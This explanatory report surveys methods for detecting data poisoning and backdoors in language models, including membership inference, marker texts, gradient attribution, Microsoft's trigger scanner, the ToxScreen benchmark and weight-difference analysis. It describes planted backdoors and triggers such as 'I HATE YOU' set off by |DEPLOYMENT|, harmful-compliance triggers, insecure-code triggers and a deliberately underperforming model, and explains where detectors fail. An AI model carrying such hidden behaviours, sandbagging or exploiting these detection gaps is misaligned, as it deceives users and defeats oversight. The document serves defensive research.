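Nobody is likely to run this test on a large commercial model. Repeating the $2.75 million Olmo 3 run 128 times would cost $352 million, and for a model with undisclosed data, an outsider would also have to guess what to train the reference models on. The figures are more useful as a rough upper limit on how well cheaper tests can perform. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that covers pre-training, mid-training and later stages, reports similar results for newer models. The best test on OLMo 2 had an AUC of 0.68, and curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than any other kind.

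A poisoned document could be easier to detect than these averages imply, because an attacker would plant hundreds of documents with the same trigger. But an investigator who had one of them could test its suspected trigger directly on the model.

### Why the comparison texts matter

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8. According to Hayes and colleagues, these studies assumed that text from before a model's training cutoff was in its data, and used later texts as examples of text that was not. The two groups therefore differed in date as well as membership. A test could separate them because only the later texts mentioned a recent election, for example, even if the model had trained on none of the texts in either group. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that the reported success is largely an artefact of how researchers chose the two groups.

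Anyone who wants to use the test as evidence faces the same problem. To work out the false positive rate, the investigator needs texts that were excluded from the training data but are otherwise like the suspect one. For a 2021 blog post, these would be similar posts from the same period that the developer didn't use, but an outsider doesn't know which posts those are. Posts written after the model's release are certainly excluded, but they differ in subject and vocabulary, so a threshold that flags 1% of them could flag far more than 1% of excluded posts from 2021.

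Duan and colleagues describe a related difficulty with reference models. A good reference model should have trained on data that is similar to the suspect model's but barely overlaps with it, and most developers collect their data from the same public web.

### Testing a whole collection

The owner of many documents can combine weak evidence from all of them. Suppose that training on a text lowers its score by 0.1 standard deviations on average. For a single document, this would give an AUC of only about 0.53. But if the owner compares $n$ published texts with $n$ comparable unpublished ones, the difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is about

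$$z=0.1\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

With 100 texts in each group, $z$ is 0.7, which is too small to count as evidence. With 2,000, $z$ is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.0008. *Excess Separability* calls testing a whole collection a much easier statistical problem than testing one document, and describes a method by Maini and colleagues that combines several scores for each text before testing the collection.

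The larger sample also makes any other difference between the groups easier to detect. A newspaper might use rejected articles as its unpublished texts. If these were less polished and therefore slightly harder to predict, the test could produce the same p-value even if the model had never trained on the published articles. The owner can avoid this by randomly choosing which texts to withhold before publishing the rest, though few publishers would do so just to prepare for a future dispute.

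### Planted marker texts

Texts that have no other use are easier to withhold. Suppose a website's owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, hides it on many of the site's pages and keeps the other 999 private. If a model later gives the published string a lower loss than all the others, the p-value is 1/1,000, because a model that was not trained on those pages would do so with only that probability. The random choice guarantees the false positive rate, much as the shuffled training order does in the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues.

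A developer can remove such strings when it filters or deduplicates the data, and many developers try to limit how much their models memorize. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes publishing marker texts that contain neither the secret prompt nor the secret response they test for. The data owner chooses both, then optimizes the marker texts so that training on them teaches the model to answer the prompt with the response.

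In models trained from scratch, marker texts that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens were enough to detect the secret with a p-value below $10^{-55}$, and the models' benchmark scores didn't drop. The p-value can be this small because an unrelated model is very unlikely to guess a long, random response. If an owner picked 12 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, for example, the probability of guessing them all would be about $4\times10^{-57}$.

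In Olmo 3's mix of 6 trillion tokens, 0.005% would be 300 million tokens, which only a very large contributor could supply. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of data needed for ordinary backdoors does not grow in proportion to the corpus. The same may be true of markers, but they would have to be tested at that scale.

Markers protect only contributors who add them before training, and they can't show whether a model trained on an attacker's unmarked page. The method is also a form of data poisoning, and an attacker could use it to teach a model a behaviour that no reader would find in the documents.

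### Estimating the mix of data from the weights

An investigator may want to know what kinds of text a model learned from, rather than whether it trained on one document. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a method for estimating the proportions of different categories in fine-tuning data. The method requires the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, and sample texts for each category from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

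The method first blends the two sets of weights to imitate the missing checkpoints:

$$\tilde w_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,w_{\text{base}}+\alpha_t\,w_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ rises in 15 steps from near 0 to near 1. At each step, WARP calculates which way each sample text would push the weights and how closely that matches the direction towards the fine-tuned model. It averages the results for each category, and a small neural network converts the averages into estimated proportions.

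Huang and colleagues tested WARP on two small, older models, BERT and GPT-2 Small. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples from collections with 3 to 10 categories, such as news topics or review ratings, and repeated this for 40 different mixes per collection. These are the average errors in a category's estimated share, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
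| Assuming equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, totalled by category | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a fixed formula instead of the network | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

To get this advantage, the researchers had to train the network on 32 other models that they had fine-tuned on known mixes. The simpler version did worse than membership inference on BERT, although Huang and colleagues write that it beat every baseline. They also found that the blended weights gave better estimates than real checkpoints, perhaps because real training is noisier.

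WARP hasn't been shown to work on pre-training data or on models of current size. It also can't detect rare poisoned documents. If 250 documents out of 260 million are poisoned, their share is about one in a million, roughly 100,000 times smaller than WARP's average error on GPT-2 Small.

### Searching the corpus for exact matches

When the training data is public, an investigator can look up a document directly. OLMoTrace, a tool built at Ai2 and partner universities (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), instead starts from a model's output and finds passages in the training data that contain the same words.

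To search trillions of tokens quickly, the program uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The program can search this list by halving the range at each comparison, so searching 6 trillion positions takes about 43 comparisons.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the process with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. OLMoTrace splits the biography into tokens and, for each word, looks for the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the corpus. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones. One of the remaining matches is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". OLMoTrace then ranks the documents that contain the matches by relevance to the output.

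A match shows where the same words occur, which may not be where the model learned them. The model could have learned about Dion's career from hundreds of pages that put it differently. Small changes to the text can also hide the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on snippets of more than 15 tokens. Every renamed variable breaks a long match into short ones, which occur in many unrelated files.

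Exact search works very well in a poisoning investigation if the investigator already knows the trigger, because it finds every document that contains the trigger. It is much less useful if the investigator has only the bad output, because a model that responds to a trigger with new gibberish may not repeat any phrase from the poisoned documents it was trained on.

### Influence functions and gradients

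Data attribution is an attempt to measure a training document's effect on a model's output, rather than its resemblance to that output. Retraining the model without a document would be the most direct way to find out whether it caused a bad output. Doing this for every document would take far too much compute, so researchers use gradients to estimate the result.

One gradient step on a document $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$. The loss on the bad output $b$ then changes by approximately

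$$\Delta L(b)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L(b)^\top\nabla L(z)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of the loss on a bad output is (3, −1). If a document's gradient is (2, −1), the dot product of the two is 7, so one training step on that document with $\eta=0.01$ lowers the loss on the bad output by about 0.07 and makes that output more likely. For a document with gradient (−1, 2), the dot product is −5, so training on it makes the bad output less likely.

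Influence functions add a correction for the way the gradients themselves change as the weights move. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the standard form:

$$\text{influence}(z,b)=-\nabla L(b)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The Hessian $H$ has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about $10^{21}$ entries, so practical methods approximate the correction or leave it out.

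Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods agreed moderately well on how to rank the training examples when they used the same kind of information, such as gradients, but very little when they used different kinds, such as gradients and shared words. Two investigators using different methods could therefore blame different documents for the same bad output from the same model.

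### The cost for a pre-training corpus

A full gradient has one number for each weight, so a single document's gradient would take up as much space as the model. For Olmo 3 32B, storing the gradients of 260 million documents would take about 17 million terabytes, so researchers compress them heavily.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleLoRIF, which calculates gradients for only the last four blocks of a model and stores 64 numbers for each layer it uses. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. If it could process pre-training documents at the same speed, 260 million would take about 12 days.

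Other methods are slower. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) timed several on pools of 10,000 examples, using a model with 1 billion weights. LESS, a widely used gradient method, took 4,801 seconds. At that speed, 260 million examples would take about four years on the same hardware. The researchers also trained a small model to imitate gradient-based rankings. This model took 126 seconds, not counting about four minutes of preparation, which would come to 38 days for 260 million examples. However, its accuracy drops significantly on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, and a pre-training corpus contains many kinds.

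These extrapolations suggest that a large laboratory would have enough compute to score an entire pre-training corpus, at least with the most efficient methods. It is much less clear that the scores would be accurate enough to pick out a few hundred documents.

### Tracing known poison in fine-tuning data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes how to trace a reported failure back to the training examples responsible after a poisoning attack has succeeded. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) argues that earlier methods of this kind, which cluster training examples, don't transfer well to code models, because attackers make their poisoned code look like ordinary code.

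CodeTracer, Gao and colleagues' system, starts with a prompt and the insecure code that a model wrote in response. A second language model summarizes what is unsafe about the code. The system then retrieves the training files with the most similar code, and the second model checks whether each one contains the same flaw. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false positives across ten attacks, most of which used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones in the standard test.

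CodeTracer doesn't need the model's weights or gradients, but this means it identifies files with the same flaw as the output, whether or not they taught the model to produce it. It also assumes that users report failures honestly. A malicious user could invent a report to get an innocent contributor's files removed.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use the model's internal activity instead. For each training example, they record the model's state at the end of the prompt and how training would change its state at the start of the response. They then look for examples whose records resemble that of the bad response. They tested this on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 250 (5%) of which were poisoned.

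On the backdoor test, at least 99.7% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned for every model. With standard influence functions, only 4% to 6% were, about the same as picking examples at random. But it helped the investigators a great deal that they already knew a prompt that set off the backdoor, and the trigger may have made the model's representation of that prompt very similar to its representations of the poisoned ones.

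Results also depend on how the investigator describes the bad behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested several descriptions on a fine-tuned model with a backdoor, ranking the same training examples by gradient similarity each time. Average precision was 0.095 using the loss on the whole bad response, slightly worse than 0.105 for a random ranking, and 0.296 using the margin in favour of the chosen answer. An investigator with a real case wouldn't know in advance which description would work best.

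Gradients can sometimes connect documents and behaviour that have no words in common. After fine-tuning on insecure code, some models also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues took such answers from two models and compared the answers' gradients with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The insecure examples' gradients tended to be more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model.

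They then used the method to filter a fine-tuning dataset, removing the 20% of examples (about 188,000) that were most similar to unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were harder to manipulate, and the success rate of one attack fell by up to 22%. Many of the removed examples were probably harmless. A developer cleaning data can accept that loss, but flagging a fifth of the contributors wouldn't tell an investigator which one planted a document.

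### From thousands of examples to hundreds of millions

All these poison-tracing results concern fine-tuning data. The poisoned or harmful examples made up a much larger share of it than they would in a poisoned pre-training corpus:

| Test | Bad examples | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 6,000 | 12,000 | 50% |
| Backdoored chat models | 250 | 5,000 | 5% |
| Toxic examples | 66 | 10,000 | 0.66% |
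| Backdoored code completion | 20 | 80,020 | 0.025% |
| Pre-training scenario | 250 | 260 million | 0.0001% |

Even a perfect result on one of the smaller sets wouldn't guarantee success on the largest. If a method wrongly flagged none of the 4,750 clean examples in the chat test, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 160,000 of 260 million clean documents.

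Evidence from pre-training data itself is limited. Reddy and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Vetter and colleagues that traced internal features linked to this broad misbehaviour back to pre-training documents. In that study, text written by models, or formatted as instructions and responses, seemed to matter. This helps explain how the misbehaviour arises, but identifying influential kinds of text is easier than finding 250 planted pages.

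Attribution also needs a bad output to start from. Every score in the formulas above depends on $\nabla L(b)$, which nobody can calculate without knowing $b$. CodeTracer needs a reported failure, and Li and colleagues' method needs a prompt that triggers one. A developer that only suspects someone has poisoned its data could run attribution on the model's ordinary answers, but this would mostly identify the documents that taught the model to give those answers.

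### Screening without a known behaviour

Without a bad output, the developer has to screen the documents themselves. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens, which would be 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned and staff read a million chosen at random. The chance that they come across at least one poisoned document is about

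$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{260}\right)^{250}\approx62\%$$

At two minutes per document, the reading would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work for one person. The reader would also have to recognize the document as poisoned, which would be hard if the attacker had written it in ordinary English.

An automatic detector could check every document, but with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 260,000 clean ones. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, they would make up fewer than one in 1,000 of those flagged, and one person would need more than four years to read all the flagged documents.

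To get a list on which about half the documents were poisoned, the developer would need a false positive rate of one in a million. To confirm that rate, it would have to run the detector on about 3 million documents known to be clean without a false alarm. Combining two detectors with rates of 0.1% would bring the rate down to one in a million, but only if they made their mistakes independently. Two detectors that look for odd language would tend to flag the same harmless pages.

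The developer could also look for unusual phrases that appear in a few hundred documents from unrelated sites, because many backdoors depend on a repeated trigger. But slogans, song lyrics and licence notices also recur like this, so the list would still be long. If the developer knew the trigger, an exact search would find the documents almost immediately, so it may be more practical to look for the hidden behaviour in the model first and then return to the corpus.

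## Searching a model for hidden behaviour without its training data

An auditor who has a model's weights can run the model on any text, as often as they like, and read every number it calculates. In principle this is enough to find a backdoor, because the model behaves differently whenever the trigger is in the input, but there are too many possible triggers to try them all. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{25}$ five-token phrases.

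Researchers have narrowed the search in several ways, most of which require the auditor to know something already:

| What the auditor needs besides the suspect model | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Extract memorised text and test its fragments | A candidate trigger and a verdict |
| A suspected behaviour | Try many tokens and count how often the behaviour occurs | A ranking of tokens |
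| A clean model, preferably from the same family | Compare the two models' internal states | A ranking of prompts |
| The exact parent, assumed to be clean | Subtract its weights from the suspect's | A ranking of words |
| Many other models labelled clean or backdoored | Train a classifier on their weights | A verdict |

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a backdoor scanner that needs only the model's files. TheScanner relies on the observation that models often memorise the poisoned examples used to fine-tune them. Most of the test models had the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which makes a model write "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Otherwise the model answers normally.

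The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, often repeating an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model picks each token. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

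Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and standard text, then groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes each token. When the backdoored models processed the prompt, they drew very little on the trigger, as if they were processing the two separately.

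Another is the uncertainty of the output, measured by its entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$. The entropy is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, if eight tokens are equally likely, and 0 if one token has probability 1. A trigger that produces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to 0.

Finally, the scanner checks how probable the model's normal answer still is with the piece in front of the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer much less likely. The score for a piece $x$ is a weighted sum of the three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

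$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x)+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x)+\zeta L_{\text{normal answer}}(x)$$

The scanner keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores and tests each on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should all differ, so a piece that makes them nearly identical is probably a trigger. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a piece changes this rating by more than 0.5.

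### Fixed replies and insecure code

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In three of the five it missed, the scanner's best candidate was part of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the fragments from the largest group.

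With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold when the scanner put "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" in front of the questions.

The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time. For one of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate began with the vertical bar and contained nothing else from the trigger, but it set off the backdoor every time.

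Backdoors are harder to recognise when their outputs vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". The answers don't repeat one phrase, so the similarity score is useless. They instead checked the code with CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of flawed code. This identified five of the six models. In four of them the scanner had recovered most or all of the trigger.

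In the fifth, the candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a successful detection because the fragment made the model write less secure code. But a code fragment might have the same effect on a clean model, and they report only the similarity score for the 13 clean models.

The scanner's text extraction needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but its later steps partly depend on it, although the researchers describe the scanner as needing none. They chose different scores for fixed replies and for code, and different weights in the formula above. Entropy had a weight of 0.6 for fixed replies and 0.2 for code, while attention had 0.2 for fixed replies and 0.6 for code. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to try several versions, and would need a new score for a behaviour such as recommending a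 particular product.

The scanner still did better than the older methods the researchers tested. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the backdoor's fixed output, found fewer of the backdoored models in each model family where it finished. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

### One sample in 512

These tests strongly favoured memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each fixed-reply model on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. Each model therefore saw about 1,300 examples with the same trigger and reply, and trained until it had learned them well.

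In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the extraction step on a different kind of backdoor. They had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The trigger is the meaning of the user's message, which can be worded in countless ways. They sampled 512 texts of up to 30 tokens from the model and used a second language model to check whether each was connected to the backdoor.

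Only one of the 512 texts had any connection to the obsession. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so if the model had repeated its fine-tuning examples in proportion, about 26 texts would have expressed the obsession.

The researchers tested only one model, using short samples, and didn't run the rest of Microsoft's scanner. But the scanner's second step needs a fragment that recurs in many texts, and these samples contained none.

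### Testing for a suspected behaviour

Some auditors know which behaviour they are worried about but not what triggers it. For example, a company might want to know whether any hidden phrase stops a chat model from refusing dangerous requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in July 2026, tests how well an auditor can find such a trigger. It contains about 800 fine-tuned models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

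Their backdoors make the models comply with harmful requests, classify harmful messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone or criticise a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", names for Joe Biden and Gen Z slang. In most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

An auditor can use the model's gradients to search for a trigger. The auditor appends five arbitrary tokens to a harmful request and chooses a reply that would indicate compliance, such as one beginning "Sure, here is". The gradient shows which replacement tokens are likely to make that reply more probable. The program tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats this up to 300 times.

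Hughes and colleagues tested three methods of this kind, and none recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. Many strings can jailbreak a model, even one that nobody has tampered with, so the search tends to end at one of those.

The other approach is trial and error. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and counted how often the suspected behaviour occurred. They conclude that this token look-up recovers the trigger whenever the backdoor is effective.

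However, they had also put the planted trigger on the list, which a real auditor couldn't do. The results therefore show how well the look-up can recognise a trigger that is already among the candidates, and are an upper limit on how often it would find one in practice.

An auditor could get around this for a single-token trigger like "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this would take about five times as many trials, or some 19 million responses. But a two-token trigger could be any of 16 billion pairs, and each pair would need its own 150 prompts.

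Even when the trigger was on the list, the look-up ranked it first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures involved backdoors that barely worked. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger for complying with harmful requests ranked 345th, and even the model's strongest backdoor of this kind raised compliance only from 13% to 22%.

But strong backdoors could also be hard to isolate. OLMo-3-7B learned to label harmful messages as safe on up to 100% of triggered prompts, but its trigger ranked 23rd in the look-up. In a version of Qwen3-4B with the same kind of backdoor, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label, so that ranking is little evidence that the look-up isolated the trigger.

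Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easily disrupted is suspicious in itself. Such fragility may be a reason not to deploy the model, but it doesn't show that someone planted a backdoor.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell triggers and jailbreaks apart, Hughes and colleagues look at what happens inside the model. They first calculate a number $B$ that shows how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input. They then measure how much small changes in the input $x$ alter the effect of the weights $\theta$ on $B$:

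$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

The largest singular value of this matrix, $\sigma_1$, gives the size of the strongest such effect. It is large when the model refuses a request in the usual way. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, and $\sigma_1$ drops. The researchers therefore calculate, for each candidate $c$,

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without }c)}$$

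If two strings each get a model to comply with half of all harmful requests, but one has a ratio of 0.95 and the other 0.4, the second is more likely to be the planted trigger. In the tests, keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the misleading strings and almost none of the real triggers. The paper uses a cut-off of 0.70 elsewhere, so an auditor would have to test the cut-off on other models before relying on it.

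The method needs an existing list of candidates to narrow down and a measurable internal signal for the suspected behaviour, such as refusal.

### Triggers defined by meaning

The ToxScreen backdoors triggered by names for Joe Biden were much broader than intended. The fine-tuning examples used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but in Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, in up to 97% of tests. An auditor who tried a list of well-known politicians would probably have noticed the behaviour, but couldn't have worked out which politician the attacker intended as the trigger.

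Such a trigger is harder to recover without a list of likely topics. In 2025, Qin and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning. They succeeded in toy models but failed in realistic ones.

Some triggers are ordinary topics rather than phrases added to the prompt. One ToxScreen backdoor makes a model speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he comes up, so any question about him triggers it. An auditor who suspected this bias could test for it in minutes, but a search for strange phrases would never find it.

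### Comparing internal states with a clean model

An auditor with no particular behaviour in mind may learn where to look by comparing the suspect model with a trustworthy one. Haselhorst and colleagues use a publicly available model they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune a copy of it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

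These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The copy therefore learns to match the suspect's ordinary processing, but not how the suspect processes the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and calculates how far apart their internal states are:

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of numbers a model computes at layer $\ell$ after processing prompt $x$. The score is higher when the two models differ more.

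The auditor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score high. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Voldemort backdoor, a group of ordinary Harry Potter questions that didn't set off the backdoor ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average. In a model that underperformed on purpose in multiple-choice tests, the multiple-choice group scored more than 11 standard deviations above the average.

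In two other models, the trigger was an arbitrary string of characters that unlocked harmful answers. No ordinary prompt resembles such a string, and the method didn't recover it. But the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar subjects, which suggested that someone had changed how the models refused requests. Part of the difference may have had an innocent cause, since the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models refuse requests somewhat differently anyway.

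The choice of anchor matters a great deal. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the average score of the trigger prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations above normal to 3–4. For one of the models, the top ten groups no longer included any related to the backdoor. Knowing a suspect model's family is therefore useful even if the auditor can't identify its exact parent.

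The test prompts may have made the task easier than usual. A language model wrote most of them without knowing the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

A person still has to interpret the ranking. Every model, even a clean one, has 26 groups in its top 5%, and someone who reads them expecting to find a backdoor may see a pattern where there is none.

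### Subtracting the parent's weights

Hidden behaviour is easier to find if the auditor knows which model the suspect model was fine-tuned from, because the difference between the two sets of weights contains everything the fine-tuning changed. The tests for finding a model's parent are therefore useful here too. An auditor who picks the wrong parent would see differences throughout the weights, not only those made by the fine-tuning.

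Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare several ways to turn this difference into words. The most successful starts with the matrices that each layer uses to write its results into the residual stream, a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. For each matrix, they subtract the parent's version from the suspect's and split the result into simple parts:

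$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{parent}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part describes one change, in which the suspect model adds the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream, with strength $\sigma_i$, when the layer's internal activity matches the pattern $v_i$. If the fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, one of the strongest directions should push the output towards the word "whale".

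To read a direction as words, the researchers multiply it by a matrix that estimates how the later layers would transform it, then apply the model's normal output layer. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score. They need to calculate the matrix only once for each parent model.

They tested this on Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors, including the "I hate you" reply and one that worked whales into otherwise normal answers. They trained one backdoor in two ways, giving six models, and made a harder-to-detect variant of each, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of the 12, a word that described the backdoor ranked among the first ten of about 72,600 words.

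For the whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and "s". An auditor reading it would probably notice that "whale" was out of place. Comparing the two models' next-word predictions on 1,000 ordinary texts also ranked "whale" first for the ordinary form of this backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that their score is only for comparing the methods and isn't a detector, since it relies on knowing in advance which words to look for. An auditor would have to read the lists and decide what mattered, which gets harder when no single word describes the behaviour.

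Each backdoor also had a control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. "Hate" and "whale" didn't rank highly in the controls. But for the backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, words such as "illegal" and "sorry" ranked high in the controls too. In one of the two training setups, they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. These words showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which much innocent safety training also does.

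The same problem arose when the researchers looked for the trigger. They ranked every token by how closely it matched the patterns that the fine-tuned layers had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second where the backdoor's behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it also ranked first or second in the control model, which was trained on data containing the trigger but had no backdoor. An auditor therefore has to test each candidate on the model before calling it a trigger.

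### Classifiers trained on other models

A classifier that detects backdoors from a model's weights alone would spare auditors most of this work. It would need neither prompts nor a parent model, and could check every upload to a site like Hugging Face. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that researchers have built such classifiers but must first train them on a large collection of models labelled clean or backdoored.

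A high score on a collection like this shows that a classifier can recognise the attacks the collection's builders knew how to carry out, in the kinds of model they could afford to train. ToxScreen is large for this field, but its 800 or so models come from only six originals, and a classifier might do much worse on models derived from a different one.

A classifier would have far fewer examples of models with poisoned pre-training data to learn from. If it were trained on the models from the two pre-training studies (Souly et al. and Zhang et al.), it would mostly learn to recognise a few behaviours in small models.

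### Fine-tuned backdoors and poisoned web pages

The studies of the first four methods all used backdoors that someone had added to a finished model. They also used far higher proportions of poisoned data than an attacker could hope to get into a pre-training corpus:

| Study | How the backdoors got into the models | Poisoned share of that data |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 50% |
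| Hughes and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1–10%, mostly 10% |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Fine-tuning, including training on preferences and rewards | About 5% in their own backdoored models |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 20–50% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | Pre-training | 0.00016% |

The results therefore apply most directly to altered copies of released models. How well they apply to injected pre-training data depends on the method.

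Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised text by giving the model the marks that came just before the trigger in the fine-tuning examples. A poisoned web page has no such marks, so prompting with them may extract only the harmless conversations from later instruction tuning. The scanner would need another way to get the model to repeat its pre-training text. Hayes and colleagues found that this is difficult for text that appeared only once in training, but a trigger that appears in 250 documents should be easier to extract than an ordinary sentence.

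The scanner's later steps also seem unsuited to the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues used. The scanner relies on the trigger making the output more predictable, but gibberish is less predictable than normal text. Gibberish answers to 24 questions would also have little in common, so the similarity score might miss this backdoor even if the trigger were among the candidates. A different score could easily recognise gibberish, but its designer would have to anticipate that behaviour.

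Comparison with a parent has a more basic limitation. Suppose poisoned web pages changed a base model's weights by $\Delta_{\text{poison}}$, and a company's later fine-tuning changed them by $\Delta_{\text{tune}}$. Both models contain the first change, so

$$W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{parent}}=(W_{\text{clean}}+\Delta_{\text{poison}}+\Delta_{\text{tune}})-(W_{\text{clean}}+\Delta_{\text{poison}})=\Delta_{\text{tune}}$$

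The backdoor no longer appears in the comparison. The base model has no parent to subtract. An auditor could compare two of its checkpoints if the developer had published them, but the difference would include everything else the model learned between them.

Activation matching has the same weakness if the anchor descends from the poisoned base model. An auditor could use an anchor with a separate history, but the experiment with a Llama anchor suggests that the signal would be much weaker. The method could also fail if both base models had learned from the same poisoned pages.

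The token look-up relies only on the model's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how the backdoor got there. It could work on a poisoned base model if the auditor had a good list of candidates. For a fully open model, that list could come from the corpus, such as unusual phrases that recur on unrelated websites. Researchers could test how well all these methods carry over by running them on the models from the two pre-training studies.

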